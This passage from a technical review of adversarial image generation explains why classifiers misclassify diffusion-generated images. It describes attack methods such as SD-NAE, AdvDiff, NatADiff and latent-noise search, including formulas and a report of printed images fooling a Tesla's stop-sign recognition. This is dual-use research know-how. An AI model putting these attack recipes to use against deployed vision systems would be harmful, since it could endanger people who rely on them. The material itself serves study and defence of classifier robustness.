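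Resolution can also matter. Lin and colleagues enlarged their pictures from 128×128 to 224×224 pixels, which roughly tripled the number of pixels but added no detail, because the software computes the new pixels from their neighbours. Enlarging softens edges and reduces contrast in fine textures such as fur or the surface of a broccoli head. ImageNet photographs are mostly larger than 224 pixels, so they are usually shrunk before classification, which keeps them sharp. A classifier that depends on texture should therefore do worse on enlarged pictures.

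The size of this effect is unclear, because Lin and colleagues' error rates also reflect the generator's mistakes and its style. A researcher could easily measure it by generating full-size pictures, shrinking a copy of each to 128 pixels, enlarging it again, and comparing the classifier's predictions on the two versions. Because both would show the same object in the same setting, any systematic difference would come from the lost detail.

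### Pictures that do not show the class

A class name can have more than one meaning. ImageNet has two classes called "crane", one for the bird and one for the machine. A generator given only the word "crane" cannot distinguish them, so it produces the same mixture of images for both. If a share p of those images show birds, a classifier that never makes a mistake will agree with the prompt label on p of the images meant as birds and 1 − p of those meant as machines. The average is 50% for any p, so a perfect classifier has an initial error rate of 50% over the two classes.

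Chen, Zhang and Romero-Soriano call such cases "semantic errors" and trace them to synonyms and homonyms in the class labels. In *Stable Diffusion is Unstable*, Du, Li and colleagues report that the prompt "a photo of a bat" produced the animal, while "a photo of a bat and a ball" produced a stick-like object instead. A heat map linking words to parts of the picture connected "bat" to that object. The other words in a prompt can determine which meaning the generator draws, so a researcher can add words to specify the intended one. One of the prompt styles that Fan and colleagues tested adds the class's broader categories, as in "Tench, Tinca tinca, cyprinid, cyprinid fish".

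Other classes have unambiguous names, but the generator has learned little about them. Baryshnikov and Ryabinin (2023), in *Hypernymy Understanding Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models via WordNet Hierarchy*, looked for such gaps using WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific. They prompted generators with a general term, such as "An image of a dog", and used an ImageNet classifier to estimate the probability that the image showed any of the ImageNet classes under that term. With 32 images per term, the probability averaged over all terms was 0.33 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 0.30 for version 2.0, where 1 would be perfect. These averages are not comparable with the error rates for single classes, because some terms, such as "organism", are hard to draw recognisably.

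Their comparison across terms is more useful for finding the cause. The scores were related to how often each concept occurred in the generators' training data, and the relation was stronger for weaker models. This suggests that the generator is the cause, because the frequency of a concept in the generator's training data has no direct effect on an ImageNet classifier. However, this is only a correlation, and rare objects may also be harder to classify.

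Fan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by comparing classifiers trained on generated images with classifiers trained on photographs. Those trained on generated images improved more slowly with additional data, which they attribute mainly to the inability of current generators to produce certain concepts. A researcher who studies a class that the generator cannot produce will find many apparent errors but few natural adversarial examples.

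### Several objects in one image

An ImageNet classifier returns one top-1 label even when a picture shows several things. Suppose a generator draws a tiger next to a roll of toilet paper (Collins and colleagues used this pair of classes to illustrate their attack). If the prompt label is "tiger" and the classifier returns "toilet paper", the researcher counts an error, even though the picture does contain toilet paper. If careful viewers say the picture is mainly of a tiger, it meets the definition of a natural adversarial example. If they name both objects, the image has no single true label and is not clear evidence of a mistake.

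Du and colleagues found that generators may also omit one of two objects named in a prompt, or blend the two. When they replaced "peak" with "peafowl" at the end of a long description of a mountain, the picture showed a peafowl and no mountain. To explain this, they compared the image at each step of the diffusion process with the finished picture and found that some subjects acquire their outline earlier than others. In their account, the faster subject determines the picture's outline and leaves no room for the slower one.

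They explain blending by the similarity between the two objects' outlines. The prompt "a photo of a silver salmon and a feather" produced a feather in the shape of a salmon. To test the explanation, they ran the first few steps with a prompt for the salmon alone, then switched to a prompt for a feather. The model drew a feather within the outline of the fish, much as it had with the combined prompt. When they switched to a prompt for a magician instead, no magician appeared, presumably because a magician's outline has too little in common with a salmon's.

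Only the second prompt differed between the runs, so this is a real intervention. It explains how a generator can produce an object that belongs to neither class. It does not show how often this happens with ordinary prompts, because Du and colleagues found most of their prompts with an optimisation method designed to make the intended object disappear. That method succeeded on 91.1% of short prompts and 81.2% of long ones. A prompt with only one class name largely avoids the problem, but captions that describe a whole scene do not. For example, the caption about the man and the tench names two things that could compete.

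### Artefacts of generation

A generated image may contain patterns that photographs lack, such as unnaturally strong contrast or a repeated texture. These can disturb a classifier that was not trained to ignore them. Several sources link such artefacts to high guidance scales. *Spatial Functa* (2023), which describes a diffusion model for ImageNet classes, reports that too little guidance gave unclear pictures, while too much gave visible boundaries between patches or exaggerated contrast. The best scale was between 4 and 5, in a test of scales up to 20. The patch boundaries may be specific to that model's design, but exaggerated contrast could also occur in other models.

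A short calculation shows why high guidance can cause trouble. The sampler combines the unprompted and prompted noise estimates as (1 − w) · ε(x_t, ∅) + w · ε(x_t, c), which is the earlier guidance formula rearranged. If the two estimates have independent errors of typical size σ, the combined estimate has an error of size

σ · √((w − 1)² + w²)

This is σ at w = 1, about 2.2σ at w = 2 and about 9.9σ at w = 7.5. The real increase must be smaller, because one network makes both estimates and its errors tend to be similar. If the two errors were identical, combining the estimates would add no error, but the effect of any difference between them grows with w.

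*What does guidance do?* (2024) gives a similar explanation, that very large guidance amplifies errors until samples fall outside the range of the original data. Its ImageNet experiments measured how far raw pixel values went beyond the valid limits of 0 and 255. To make a valid image, software sets these values to the nearest limit, which leaves flat areas of extreme brightness or darkness.

An artefact that people don't notice may still change the classifier's prediction, producing a natural adversarial example. If the artefact is obvious, the image is unrealistic and no longer qualifies. Collins and colleagues think visible artefacts inflated the success rate of one version of their attack on ViT-H, because its image quality scores were much worse than those of the other versions. That inference is reasonable, but the attack was also pushing those images towards a wrong class, so the result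 cannot show how often artefacts cause errors in unaltered seed images.

### Generators trained on adversarial images

A generator reproduces regularities in its training images, including some that people do not notice. Beerens and colleagues used this to build a generator whose ordinary output fools a classifier. They began with the MNIST training images and the small convolutional network described above, and proceeded as follows:

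1. They attacked all 60,000 training images with projected gradient descent, which changes an image in many small steps that increase the classifier's error and keeps the total change below a limit.
2. The attack succeeded on 86.5% of them and gave 51,918 altered digits that the network misclassified.
3. They trained a new diffusion model on these altered digits, each with its original label, so that an altered 3 still had the label "3".
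4. They asked the new model for 100 images of each digit and ran the network on the results.

The network misclassified 93.6% of the 1,000 new images. For the digit 9, it never returned the requested label. The attack could change each image by at most 2, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes to its 784 pixels, whose values run from 0 to 1. Spread evenly, that is about 7% of the brightness range per pixel.

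The diffusion model learned only from successful attacks, so the 93.6% should be compared with 100%, and a small part of the effect was lost. That 93.6% is higher than the attack's 86.5% therefore doesn't mean the generator was more effective. The 93.6% is also an initial error rate, so it includes any images in which the model drew the digit badly.

Beerens and colleagues also compared the wrong digits the network returned for generated images with those it returned for attacked training images. They correlated the two patterns of predictions for each requested digit, and the correlations ranged from 0.79 to 0.98, although the diffusion model had never received the wrong labels. This suggests that the model reproduced the attack's specific changes, since merely poor images would be unlikely to match so closely.

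In a further experiment, they replaced 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the clean images with attacked versions, trained a separate model on each mixture, and generated 100 images per digit from each model. Classification accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the share of attacked images. The models differed only in this share, so the experiment is good evidence that the attacked images caused the drop.

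The perturbation enters through the training data and nobody alters the finished images, so those that look like realistic digits meet the wide definition of a natural adversarial example. This process probably causes few of the errors from large public generators. If the proportional relation held for them too, causing many errors would require a noticeable share of their training images to be adversarial. Beerens and colleagues also tested the generated digits on the same network they had attacked, and left images that fool several independent classifiers to future work. Their result is more relevant to someone who trains a generator on a small collection that an attacker could have altered.

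### What the guidance scale does to the error rate

The guidance scale affects several of these causes. In effect, it raises the probability of the class given the image to the power of the scale. *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (2021) derives the same rule for an older method in which a separate classifier steers the generator. Suppose this classifier gives "broccoli" a probability of 0.9 for one picture and 0.6 for another. At a scale of 1, guidance favours the clearer picture by a factor of 1.5. At 7.5 the factor is 1.5^7.5, or about 21, so the generator produces mostly clear examples and few borderline ones.

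*Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) measured the trade-off on ImageNet. Precision here is the share of generated images that fall among real images in a feature space, and recall is the share of real images that fall among generated ones.

| Guidance scale | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no guidance) | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
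| 2 | 0.84 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.37 |

As the scale rose from 0 to 4, precision rose by 0.16 and recall fell by 0.28. Most of the gain in precision came early, while recall kept falling. These scales apply to steering by a separate classifier and aren't directly comparable to the 7.5 that Lin and colleagues used with Stable Diffusion.

The same trade-off appears when a generator guides sampling by combining its predictions with and without the prompt, as Stable Diffusion does. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) reports that stronger guidance improved individual images but reduced their variety. On ImageNet, the Fréchet inception distance was best with only a little guidance, while the Inception Score, which uses a classifier's outputs to assess images, was best with a lot.

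In the formula from the previous section, e = (1 − q) · a + q · (1 − b), stronger guidance should at first lower q, because fewer images miss the class, and a, because the images that show the class are more typical and easier to recognise. At very high scales, artefacts should raise a again. The initial error rate should therefore fall as guidance increases, reach a minimum, and then rise.

Fan and colleagues measured the falling part by generating 50 images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes under many combinations of generator, prompt and guidance scale. They classified each set of 50,000 with a vision transformer that was 86.2% accurate on photographs. Their score, recognisability, is the F1 score averaged over the classes. F1 combines the share of a class's images that receive its label with the share of images given that label that came from the class's prompt. The first share,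 averaged over all classes, equals 1 − e, so recognisability is closely related to the initial error rate but not equal to it.

With the prompts held fixed, a higher guidance scale raised recognisability and lowered diversity. Fan and colleagues therefore recommend a lower scale than the usual default for generating training images. Baryshnikov and Ryabinin likewise note that a higher scale generally brings images closer to their captions but makes them less varied.

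Fan and colleagues' score relies on a classifier's predictions, so, like the results for newer generators, it cannot separate a change in q from a change in a. Higher guidance reduces apparent errors within the usual range, but whether it makes the classifier's own mistakes less frequent will remain unclear until human viewers label the images generated at each guidance scale.

### Objects that only the model recognises

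A model can also recognise an object that people do not accept as genuine. Sato, Yue and colleagues (2023) studied this error in *Intriguing Properties of Diffusion Models*. They wrote prompts that kept the object's name but removed the features by which people identify it. For a stop sign, these were shape, colour, text and surface pattern. One prompt changed all four by specifying a blue square stop sign with "hello" on it and a checkerboard paint pattern.

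They generated 50 images for each combination of changes with each of three diffusion models, without any optimisation. They then tested four classifiers, which they had trained on objects cut out of COCO, a large collection of labelled everyday scenes. They also tested five object detectors, which locate objects in a picture and can report that there are none. The figures below are the average shares of images in which the models recognised a stop sign.

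| | DALL-E 2 | Stable Diffusion 2 | DeepFloyd IF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers, plain prompt | 100% | 69% | 99% |
| Classifiers, all four features changed | 51% | 47% | 78% |
| Detectors, plain prompt | 95% | 74% | 98% |
| Detectors, all four features changed | 6% | 28% | 32% |

The classifiers still gave the original label to at least 47% of the altered stop signs, 38% of the altered fire hydrants and 16% of the altered horses. Sato and colleagues call this the natural attack capability of diffusion models. They also printed 11 images and held them up to a Tesla Model 3, which displayed a stop sign for eight. They had chosen the 11 for their high detector scores, and the effect was less reliable at other distances.

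The prompt label and the prediction are both "stop sign", but the true label is not. This is the fourth case in the previous section's table, a wrong image that passes unnoticed. The result suggests that b, the share of off-class pictures to which a classifier still gives the prompt label, can be large when the generator draws something related to the requested object. But these prompts were designed to produce such pictures, so 47% is not an estimate of b for ordinary prompts.

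The large gap between classifiers and detectors suggests that forced choice explains part of the effect. A classifier has to pick one of the COCO classes, and COCO has no class for other road signs, so "stop sign" may be the closest available label for a blue square sign. A detector can return no detection, and the detectors recognised far fewer of the fully altered signs, though their rates of 28% and 32% are still too high to dismiss.

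The evidence about what people see in these images is weaker than it first appears. Sato and colleagues asked 82 people whether the named object appeared in each picture. For DeepFloyd IF images with only the text changed, they said yes 7% of the time, while detectors found a stop sign in 88% of such images. But they said yes only 65% of the time for photographs of real stop signs, so some participants must have missed the sign or understood the question differently. The study included just three images per prompt, all of which had fooled at least one detector. Of the three diffusion models in the table, it covered only DeepFloyd IF. The 47% figure comes from Stable Diffusion 2, so nobody checked how many of those images still looked like stop signs to people.

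Sato and colleagues attribute the effect largely to non-robust features, patterns that help to predict a class but mean nothing to people. To test this, they trained one ResNet-50 on ordinary images and another on images processed to remove such patterns. If the patterns were responsible, the second network should lose more accuracy when the visible features disappeared. For stop signs, its accuracy fell by an average of 31 percentage points, compared with 15 for the first network. The difference came mostly from DALL-E 2 images, where the drops were 66 and 30 points. For the other two generators, the gap was six points, or three images out of 50.

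The results for fire hydrants support this explanation less well. Sato and colleagues report a larger average drop for the network trained on processed images, but the difference comes entirely from DeepFloyd IF images. On images from DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion 2, that network's drop was slightly smaller than the ordinary network's. The test failed for horses because the network trained on processed images recognised at most 40% of the unaltered pictures.

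They also considered whether the generator and the classifier might share quirks because they had learned from the same images. They split three small datasets in half, trained a diffusion model and a classifier on each half, and tested every pairing. On CIFAR-10, classifiers labelled an average of 69% of generated images correctly when both models had used the same half, and about 66% when they had used different halves. On Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing, the average was one point higher when the halves differed, and on MNIST every pairing scored 100%. Sharing training images therefore seems to matter little, at least for ordinary generated images. The test did not include images with their visible features removed.

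Another possible cause is the setting. The prompts did not remove the post or the road, so a blue square sign may still stand on one beside the other. A classifier that relies on such surroundings would recognise the picture even without an imperceptible pattern. Sato and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not establish the root causes.

### Which causes experiments have isolated

Training on adversarial images is the cause with the strongest experimental evidence. Beerens and colleagues changed only the share of attacked images in the training data, and the error rate rose with it. Little separate evidence is needed for ordinary test error, because every classifier with less than perfect accuracy has it. The same digit experiment without attacked images shows that this error carries over to generated images.

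For several other causes, an experiment has isolated one step of the explanation. Du and colleagues showed how two objects can blend in a picture by changing the prompt partway through generation, but this doesn't show how often a classifier fails on such pictures. Their bat example shows that the rest of a prompt can change which meaning of a word the generator draws. Fan and colleagues measured recognisability at different guidance scales, but did not separate better pictures from ones that are just easier to classify. In the textual inversion experiment, matching ImageNet's photographs more closely reduced errors, but both the style of the pictures and the meaning of the class name may have changed.

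The rest of the explanation is inference. The evidence for shortcut cues is three gradient maps, some plausible examples and an attack that also changed other things. The effect of enlargement is inferred from what is known about lost detail, and the effect of artefacts from visible damage in images that could have been misclassified for other reasons. Non-robust features may explain why the classifier recognises objects that people do not see, but only some of Sato and colleagues' comparisons support this.

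## Attacks that start from a generated image

An attacker who wants a misclassified image from a diffusion model can change the latent noise, the encoding of the prompt or the sampling steps. Song and colleagues search the latent noise of a GAN, which generates an image in one step. In SD-NAE, Lin and colleagues keep the noise fixed and change how Stable Diffusion encodes the class word. *AdvDiff* (Dai, Liang and Xiao, 2023) and NatADiff (Collins and colleagues) alter the partly denoised image during sampling. All four methods use the gradient of a classifier, so the attacker needs access to the classifier's internals. None retrains the generator during the attack.

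| Method | Held fixed | Changed | Seed image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | class label | latent noise | image from the first noise vector |
| SD-NAE (Lin and colleagues) | latent noise, rest of the prompt | embedding of the class word | image from the original prompt |
| AdvDiff (Dai and colleagues) | class label | partly denoised image at each step, starting noise between passes | none |
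| NatADiff (Collins and colleagues) | starting noise | influence of the prompt, partly denoised image at each step | none |

### Searching the latent noise

Song and colleagues choose a class y to depict and a wrong class ỹ that the target classifier F should return. They draw a random vector z⁰, and the image g(z⁰, y) is the seed image. Starting from z = z⁰, they adjust z by gradient steps to reduce the loss L = L₀ + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂, where

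- L₀ = −log p_F(ỹ | g(z, y))
- L₁ = (1/d) · Σᵢ max(|zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − δ, 0)
- L₂ = −log p_c(y | g(z, y))

Here p_F is the probability that F assigns to a class, d is the number of components in z, δ is a small tolerance, and c is an auxiliary classifier trained together with the GAN. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ scale the second and third terms.

Only L₀ serves to fool the classifier F, and it falls as F becomes more confident in the wrong class. L₁ keeps the search near its starting vector by adding to the loss when any component moves more than δ. This is meant to keep the images varied, because without L₁ the search might end at the same image of a class from every starting vector.

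L₁ penalizes moves beyond δ but doesn't forbid them, so the search can exceed δ if L₀ falls by enough. Song and colleagues used δ = 0.1 and λ₁ = 100 for some of their attacks on handwritten digits. If z has 128 components (an illustrative size), moving one of them by 0.6 adds a weighted penalty of about 0.4, while moving all of them by 0.6 adds 50. Raising the probability of the wrong class from 1% to 50% reduces L₀ by 3.9. A few components can therefore move a long way, but most have to stay close to their starting values.

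L₂ is meant to preserve the true label. It rises when the auxiliary classifier c stops recognising class y, which discourages the search from turning a 3 into an 8. This helps only if c and F make different mistakes, which Song and colleagues hypothesise that they do. In all their experiments on handwritten digits, they set λ₂ to zero, so nothing in the loss directly protected the true label and the human judges had to catch any digit that had changed.

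After a fixed number of steps, between 100 and 500, the algorithm tests the last image. If F returns ỹ, the search ends. Otherwise the algorithm restarts from a new z⁰, as many times as needed. Every completed search therefore produces a misclassified image, and the published success rates are the shares of these images that human judges assigned to the requested class.

The algorithm never tests F on the seed image. If F already returns ỹ for g(z⁰, y), then L₀ is low from the start and L₁ is zero, so the search may barely move and will probably return something close to the seed. The algorithm keeps only successful starting points, so such seeds will also be more common among its outputs than among random images.

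Song and colleagues explain the attack's success with a linear approximation. Suppose the classifier's score for an image is roughly w·z + b. Moving each component of z by a small amount ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the score by ε Σ|wᵢ|. This sum grows with the number of components, so many tiny changes can add up to a different prediction. They also assume that F classifies g(z⁰, y) correctly for every z⁰. Taken literally, this would rule out the attack, since the generator could have drawn the final vector too. The assumption makes sense only for starting points, where screening enforces it but the algorithm does not check it.

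A second version of the attack adds a small, adjustable perturbation to the generated image. On handwritten digits, the perturbation could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Because of this perturbation, the outputs are unrestricted adversarial examples but not natural ones.

### Changing the class word

Stable Diffusion splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a vector for each one, its embedding. A text encoder E then combines the embeddings into the encoding e that steers the sampler. SD-NAE adjusts only the embedding of the class word. If "broccoli" is the token at position k, the method replaces its embedding e_k with an adjustable vector ê_k and solves

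min over ê_k of L(F(G(z; e)), ỹ) + λ · R(ê_k, e_k), where e = E(e₀, …, ê_k, …, e_{K−1})

The first term is the cross-entropy loss, which is small when F returns the wrong class ỹ. An attacker who would accept any wrong class can instead maximise the loss for the prompt label. R penalises the distance between the new embedding and the original, with weight λ. The search begins with ê_k = e_k, so the image before the first step is an ordinary Stable Diffusion image. The researchers had screened this seed image.

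They ran 20 steps of Adam, a standard optimiser that adapts the step size for each number separately, with a learning rate of 0.001. Adam usually changes each component of the embedding by no more than about the learning rate per step, so 20 steps move it by at most about 0.02. Lin and colleagues note that λ can often be zero because so few steps already limit the total change. They counted a run as successful if F misclassified the image at any step, and the first misclassified image appeared after 9.66 steps on average.

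Changing the class word could also change the object. To test this, the researchers moved an embedding by increasing amounts in a fixed random direction, and the object stayed recognisable after small shifts. This test is limited because an attack follows the direction that changes the prediction fastest, which may alter the object sooner than a random direction does. The broccoli runs provide more direct evidence. Of 400 images made during optimisation, 24 (6%) did not look like normal broccoli, compared with 8% of the initial images, so there is no sign that optimisation made such images more common. But successive images from one run resemble each other, so the 24 could come from just a few runs.

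Lin and colleagues chose to change the class word after trying two alternatives. Changing the latent noise z succeeded in 10% of runs and changing the whole encoding e in 20%, against 43.5% for the class word. They suspect that the latent noise does badly because the sampler processes it repeatedly. To calculate how a change in z affects the prediction, the optimiser has to trace the gradient back through all 20 sampling steps. The prompt is fed in again at every step, including the last, so part of its gradient passes through far fewer steps.

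This does not explain why the whole encoding did worse than the class word, since both enter at every step. A plausible reason is that the whole encoding covers every position in the prompt, including the padding that brings it to a fixed length. Changes to the padding may have little effect on the broccoli.

### Pushing the sampler at each step

In ordinary sampling with fresh noise, a diffusion model computes the next, less noisy image as x_{t−1} = m_t + σ_t · n. Here m_t is the mean that the model predicts from the current image and the prompt, σ_t is the noise level of the step, and n is a new random vector. AdvDiff adds a push from the target classifier:

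x*_{t−1} = x_{t−1} + s · σ_t² · ∇ log p_F(ỹ | x_{t−1})

The scale s controls the strength of the push. Dai and colleagues derive the formula from Bayes' theorem. They want the sampler to draw from its usual normal distribution, reweighted by the probability that F gives to the wrong class. If the logarithm of that probability is roughly linear near m_t, with gradient h, the reweighted density is proportional to

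exp(−‖x − m_t‖² / 2σ_t² + h · (x − m_t))

This is the same normal distribution with its mean moved by σ_t² · h, and AdvDiff multiplies the shift by s.

The push has little effect early on, because the classifier was trained on clean pictures and cannot classify an image that is still mostly noise. AdvDiff therefore also adjusts the starting noise. After a complete pass, it computes the gradient of the wrong class's log-probability at the finished image, adds a multiple of it to the starting noise, and runs the sampler again. Dai and colleagues used ten passes for handwritten digits and five for ImageNet. Unlike SD-NAE, AdvDiff does not trace this gradient back through the sampler. That saves computation, but the gradient may not be the best direction in which to change the noise.

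As an earlier section described, such guidance often yields almost the same picture as the model would have made without it. Collins and colleagues think this happens because the diffusion model pulls the image towards realistic pictures while the classifier pulls it towards the nearest image with the wrong label. The easiest compromise is a realistic picture with a tiny perturbation. NatADiff is designed to produce visible features of the wrong class instead, and it begins with the prompt. The sampler uses the noise estimate

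ε̂ = ε(x_t, ∅) + (1 − κ) · w · v_y + κ · ρ · v_both

where v_y is the difference that the ordinary prompt makes to the noise estimate, and v_both is the difference made by a prompt that names both classes, such as "toilet paper and tiger". The scales w and ρ set the strength of the two prompts. The mixing weight κ (written μ in the paper) runs from 0, which leaves only the ordinary prompt, to 1, which leaves only the joint one. Collins and colleagues used 0.2 throughout.

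NatADiff also pushes with the classifier's gradient, but changes how it computes it:

1. At each step, the method estimates the finished image and gives the classifier this estimate, so that the classifier does not have to interpret noise.
2. It averages the classifier's scores over several transformed copies of the estimate. Tiny adversarial patterns tend to lose their effect when a picture is cropped or rotated, so averaging favours larger, visible features.
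3. It scales the gradient to length 1 before applying it with strength s.

Timesteps count down to zero, and the push begins at timestep 700. Before that, only the prompts steer the image. At some steps the method adds noise back and repeats the denoising, so that the diffusion model can correct a bad position. If the classifier does not return ỹ for the finished image, NatADiff starts again from the same noise with larger κ and s.

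### The unguided twin image

AdvDiff and NatADiff both intervene before the image is finished, so neither produces a seed image to check. The nearest equivalent is the unguided twin, an image made from the same latent noise with the adversarial terms switched off. For AdvDiff, this requires setting both the strength of the adversarial guidance and the change to the starting noise to zero. For NatADiff, both s and κ must be zero, because the joint prompt would otherwise keep adding features of the wrong class.

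Everything else that determines the image has to stay the same, including any noise the sampler draws along the way and the noise NatADiff adds when it repeats a step. AdvDiff uses information from the classifier to change its starting noise between passes, so its twin should use the starting noise from the first pass.

For AdvDiff with fresh noise at every step, the twin is more than an analogy. Writing h for the gradient again, the formula for the push becomes

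x*_{t−1} = m_t + σ_t · (n + s · σ_t · h)

An ordinary sampler would have produced the same image if it had drawn n + s · σ_t · h instead of n. The attack is therefore a search over noise, like that of Song and colleagues, except that it covers all the random vectors the sampler uses. The search starts from the noise that produces the twin. This equivalence fails for a deterministic sampler, where σ_t is zero, and Dai and colleagues give a separate version of their attack for DDIM.

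A twin is most informative when it closely resembles the guided image, as it often does with AdvDiff. If F also misclassifies such a twin, there is little reason to attribute the error to the attack. NatADiff pairs clearly differ in the examples that Collins and colleagues show. The guided image may show a different tiger in a different place, and F could misclassify the two pictures for unrelated reasons, so comparing them cannot establish what caused a particular error. Over a large batch, however, the difference between the error rates of guided images and twins still measures the attack's average effect, because both groups share the same noise and prompts.

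### Why a correct seed can lie close to an error

A seed image that passes screening may still be only a short distance from one that fails. This follows from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a property of high-dimensional normal distributions. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, use it to derive an upper limit on how robust any classifier can be on images from a generator. For any set of vectors A, if a random vector from the standard normal distribution falls in A with probability Φ(a), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a single standard normal variable, then it lies within distance η of A with probability at least Φ(a + η).

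Fawzi and colleagues apply this to changes in the prediction, but A can also be a set of errors. For the prompt "broccoli", let μ be the share of latent noise vectors that produce a picture of broccoli that F misclassifies. Then a = Φ⁻¹(μ), which is negative when μ is below one half. In that case, setting η = −a gives Φ(a + η) = Φ(0) = 1/2, so at least half of all latent vectors lie within a distance of −Φ⁻¹(μ) of one that produces a misclassified picture.

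For μ = 10%, that distance is 1.28, which is about 4% of the length of a typical latent vector for a 128×128 Stable Diffusion image like those of Lin and colleagues. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the picture, so an image of this size starts from d = 16 × 16 × 4 = 1,024 random numbers. The vector's length is typically close to √d, or about 32, and two independent vectors are about 45 apart.

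| Share of vectors that give errors | Half of all vectors lie within | As a share of typical length | 90% of all vectors lie within |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28 | 4% | 2.56 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 7% | 3.61 |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 10% | 4.37 |

These figures include the misclassified vectors themselves, which are at distance zero. Screening removes them, but a slightly weaker bound holds for the rest. With μ = 10%, at least 50% of all vectors are within 1.28 of an error, and 10% are errors, so at least 40 of the remaining 90 percentage points, or 44% of the screened seeds, are within 1.28 of one. Within 2.56, the share is at least 89%. Even if a classifier is wrong on only one broccoli image in a thousand, about half of its correctly classified seeds are within a tenth of the typical vector length of an error.

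The argument assumes that the latent noise follows a standard normal distribution, as it does in most generators, and that the image is a function of that noise. If the sampler draws fresh noise at every step, the draws together form one longer normal vector, and the same reasoning applies. The classifier can be of any kind. Fawzi and colleagues also assume that the generator is smooth, meaning that a small change in z cannot change the image by more than a known amount, but they need this only for distances between images, not between latent vectors.

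A short distance in latent space therefore doesn't guarantee that the two pictures look alike. The misclassified neighbour of a seed also shows broccoli, since the set A contains only images of broccoli, but it may be a visibly different head. The distance also depends on counting only genuine errors in μ. In the invented batch from an earlier section, using the initial error rate of 18% instead of the true 11% would shorten the distance from 1.23 to 0.92.

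The inequality is exact when a flat boundary separates the errors from everything else, which is the worst case for an attacker. For any other shape with the same μ, more vectors lie within a given distance of an error. Fawzi and colleagues compared their limits with measured distances, using a GAN with 100 latent components. On photographs of house numbers, their limit implied that a change of at most 1.6% of the typical latent length would alter the prediction for a quarter of the images. The measured change was 0.6% to 0.7%. On CIFAR-10, the limit was the same and the measured change was 0.25% to 0.36%. But a changed prediction isn't always an error, because a small change in z can also turn a picture of one digit into a picture of another.

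Other researchers have used the same inequality without a generator. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) applies it to images with random noise added to their pixels, and concludes from classifiers' error rates on these images that most of them must be close to an error. It also tests how well a flat boundary predicts the distance from a clean image to the nearest error, and the predictions are rough at best. In one example the predicted distance was 0.081 and an attack found an error at 0.159. In another the prediction was 0.246 and the attack found an error at 0.189.

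*Adversarial Spheres* (2018) makes a similar argument for an artificial data set but warns that real ones may be more complicated, citing adversarial training, which has made classifiers more robust without reducing their test error. According to *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020), theories of this kind depend on the images of each class having a concentrated distribution. Latent noise is concentrated by design, but whether photographs are is an open empirical question, so the argument is better supported for generated seed images than for photographs.

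### Why gradient steps can miss a nearby error

Lin and colleagues succeeded in only 10% of runs when they changed the latent noise, which seems odd if errors are so close. They had chosen classes on which the classifier agreed with at least 90% of the prompts, so μ was probably somewhat below 10%, but in the table, a μ in that range increases the distances only moderately.

The inequality guarantees that an error exists nearby but doesn't give its location. If the boundary is flat, a seed 1.28 away from the errors can reach them with a step of that length only by moving straight towards them. A step of the same length in a random direction would typically cover only about 0.04 of that distance, because in 1,024 dimensions almost all of a random step goes sideways. The attacker therefore depends on the gradient to find the right direction. If the gradient becomes unreliable when backpropagated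 through 20 sampling steps, the attacker may be unable to reach an error 1.28 away in practice.

The search may also have been too short. If Lin and colleagues used the same optimiser settings for the latent noise as for the class word, each of the 1,024 components could move by about 0.02, and the whole vector by at most about 0.02 × √1,024 = 0.64, half the distance in question. The inequality guarantees an error within 0.64 for only 18% of correctly classified seeds when μ = 10%, and for 11% when μ = 5%. A success rate of 10% would then be unsurprising even with a good gradient. Repeating the experiment with larger steps would help separate the two explanations.

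A related test suggests that larger steps can turn the image into nonsense. Lin and colleagues also applied the latent search of Song and colleagues to a GAN for ImageNet, and even with the best settings they found, only 14% of runs succeeded. In some failures the image hardly changed, and in others it turned into nonsense, which they attribute to latent vectors unlike any the GAN had received in training. A change of 1.28 leaves an ordinary vector's length between about 31 and 33, so the errors that the inequality guarantees do not involve such unusual vectors when they lie within that distance. A search that ends in nonsense has therefore probably gone past closer errors, or moved in a direction where there were none.

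## Screening the seed images step by step

The success rates of 10%, 14% and 43.5% in these experiments all come from runs that began with a correctly classified seed image. Lin and colleagues describe how they chose their seeds in enough detail for others to copy:

1. They kept the 25 of their 100 random ImageNet classes on which the ResNet-50 had reached 90% accuracy, and dropped the rest.
2. From the 25 they chose ten by hand whose meaning was clear to them: broccoli, candle, forklift, fountain, gorilla, strawberry, hamster, jellyfish, lion and microphone.
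3. For each of the ten, they kept 20 latent noise vectors whose images the ResNet-50 labelled correctly.
4. They ran the optimisation once from each vector, which made 200 runs.

Lin and colleagues screen the vectors by keeping only the correctly classified ones, so they can attribute a later error to their optimisation and not to the generator.

Dropping the weak classes would still have left some misclassified images. In a class with exactly 90% accuracy, 20 fresh images contain two misclassified ones on average, and the chance that all 20 are classified correctly is 0.9²⁰, or 12%. The class filter reduces the number of images that have to be generated, and it removes classes that the generator or the classifier handles badly.

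It also limits the 43.5% figure to ten familiar objects that the classifier usually gets right. In a class with more errors, the isoperimetric argument implies that the seeds are closer to an error, so the same attack might succeed more often.

For the comparison with the GAN, Lin and colleagues again prepared 20 correctly classified seeds per class. The gap between 14% and 43.5% therefore can't be due to one generator producing more images that were misclassified from the start.

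### A general procedure

The same idea works with any generator that can reproduce an image from saved noise. The version below makes the human check of each seed explicit and logs the rejected images.

```
input: prompt label y, generator g, target classifier F, number of seeds n

seeds = empty list
log   = empty list

while seeds has fewer than n entries:
    draw latent noise z, and save any noise the sampler adds later
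    x = g(z, y), resized and stored as the attack will use it
    o = O(x)                  # viewers name the class without seeing F(x)
    if o differs from y, or x looks unrealistic:
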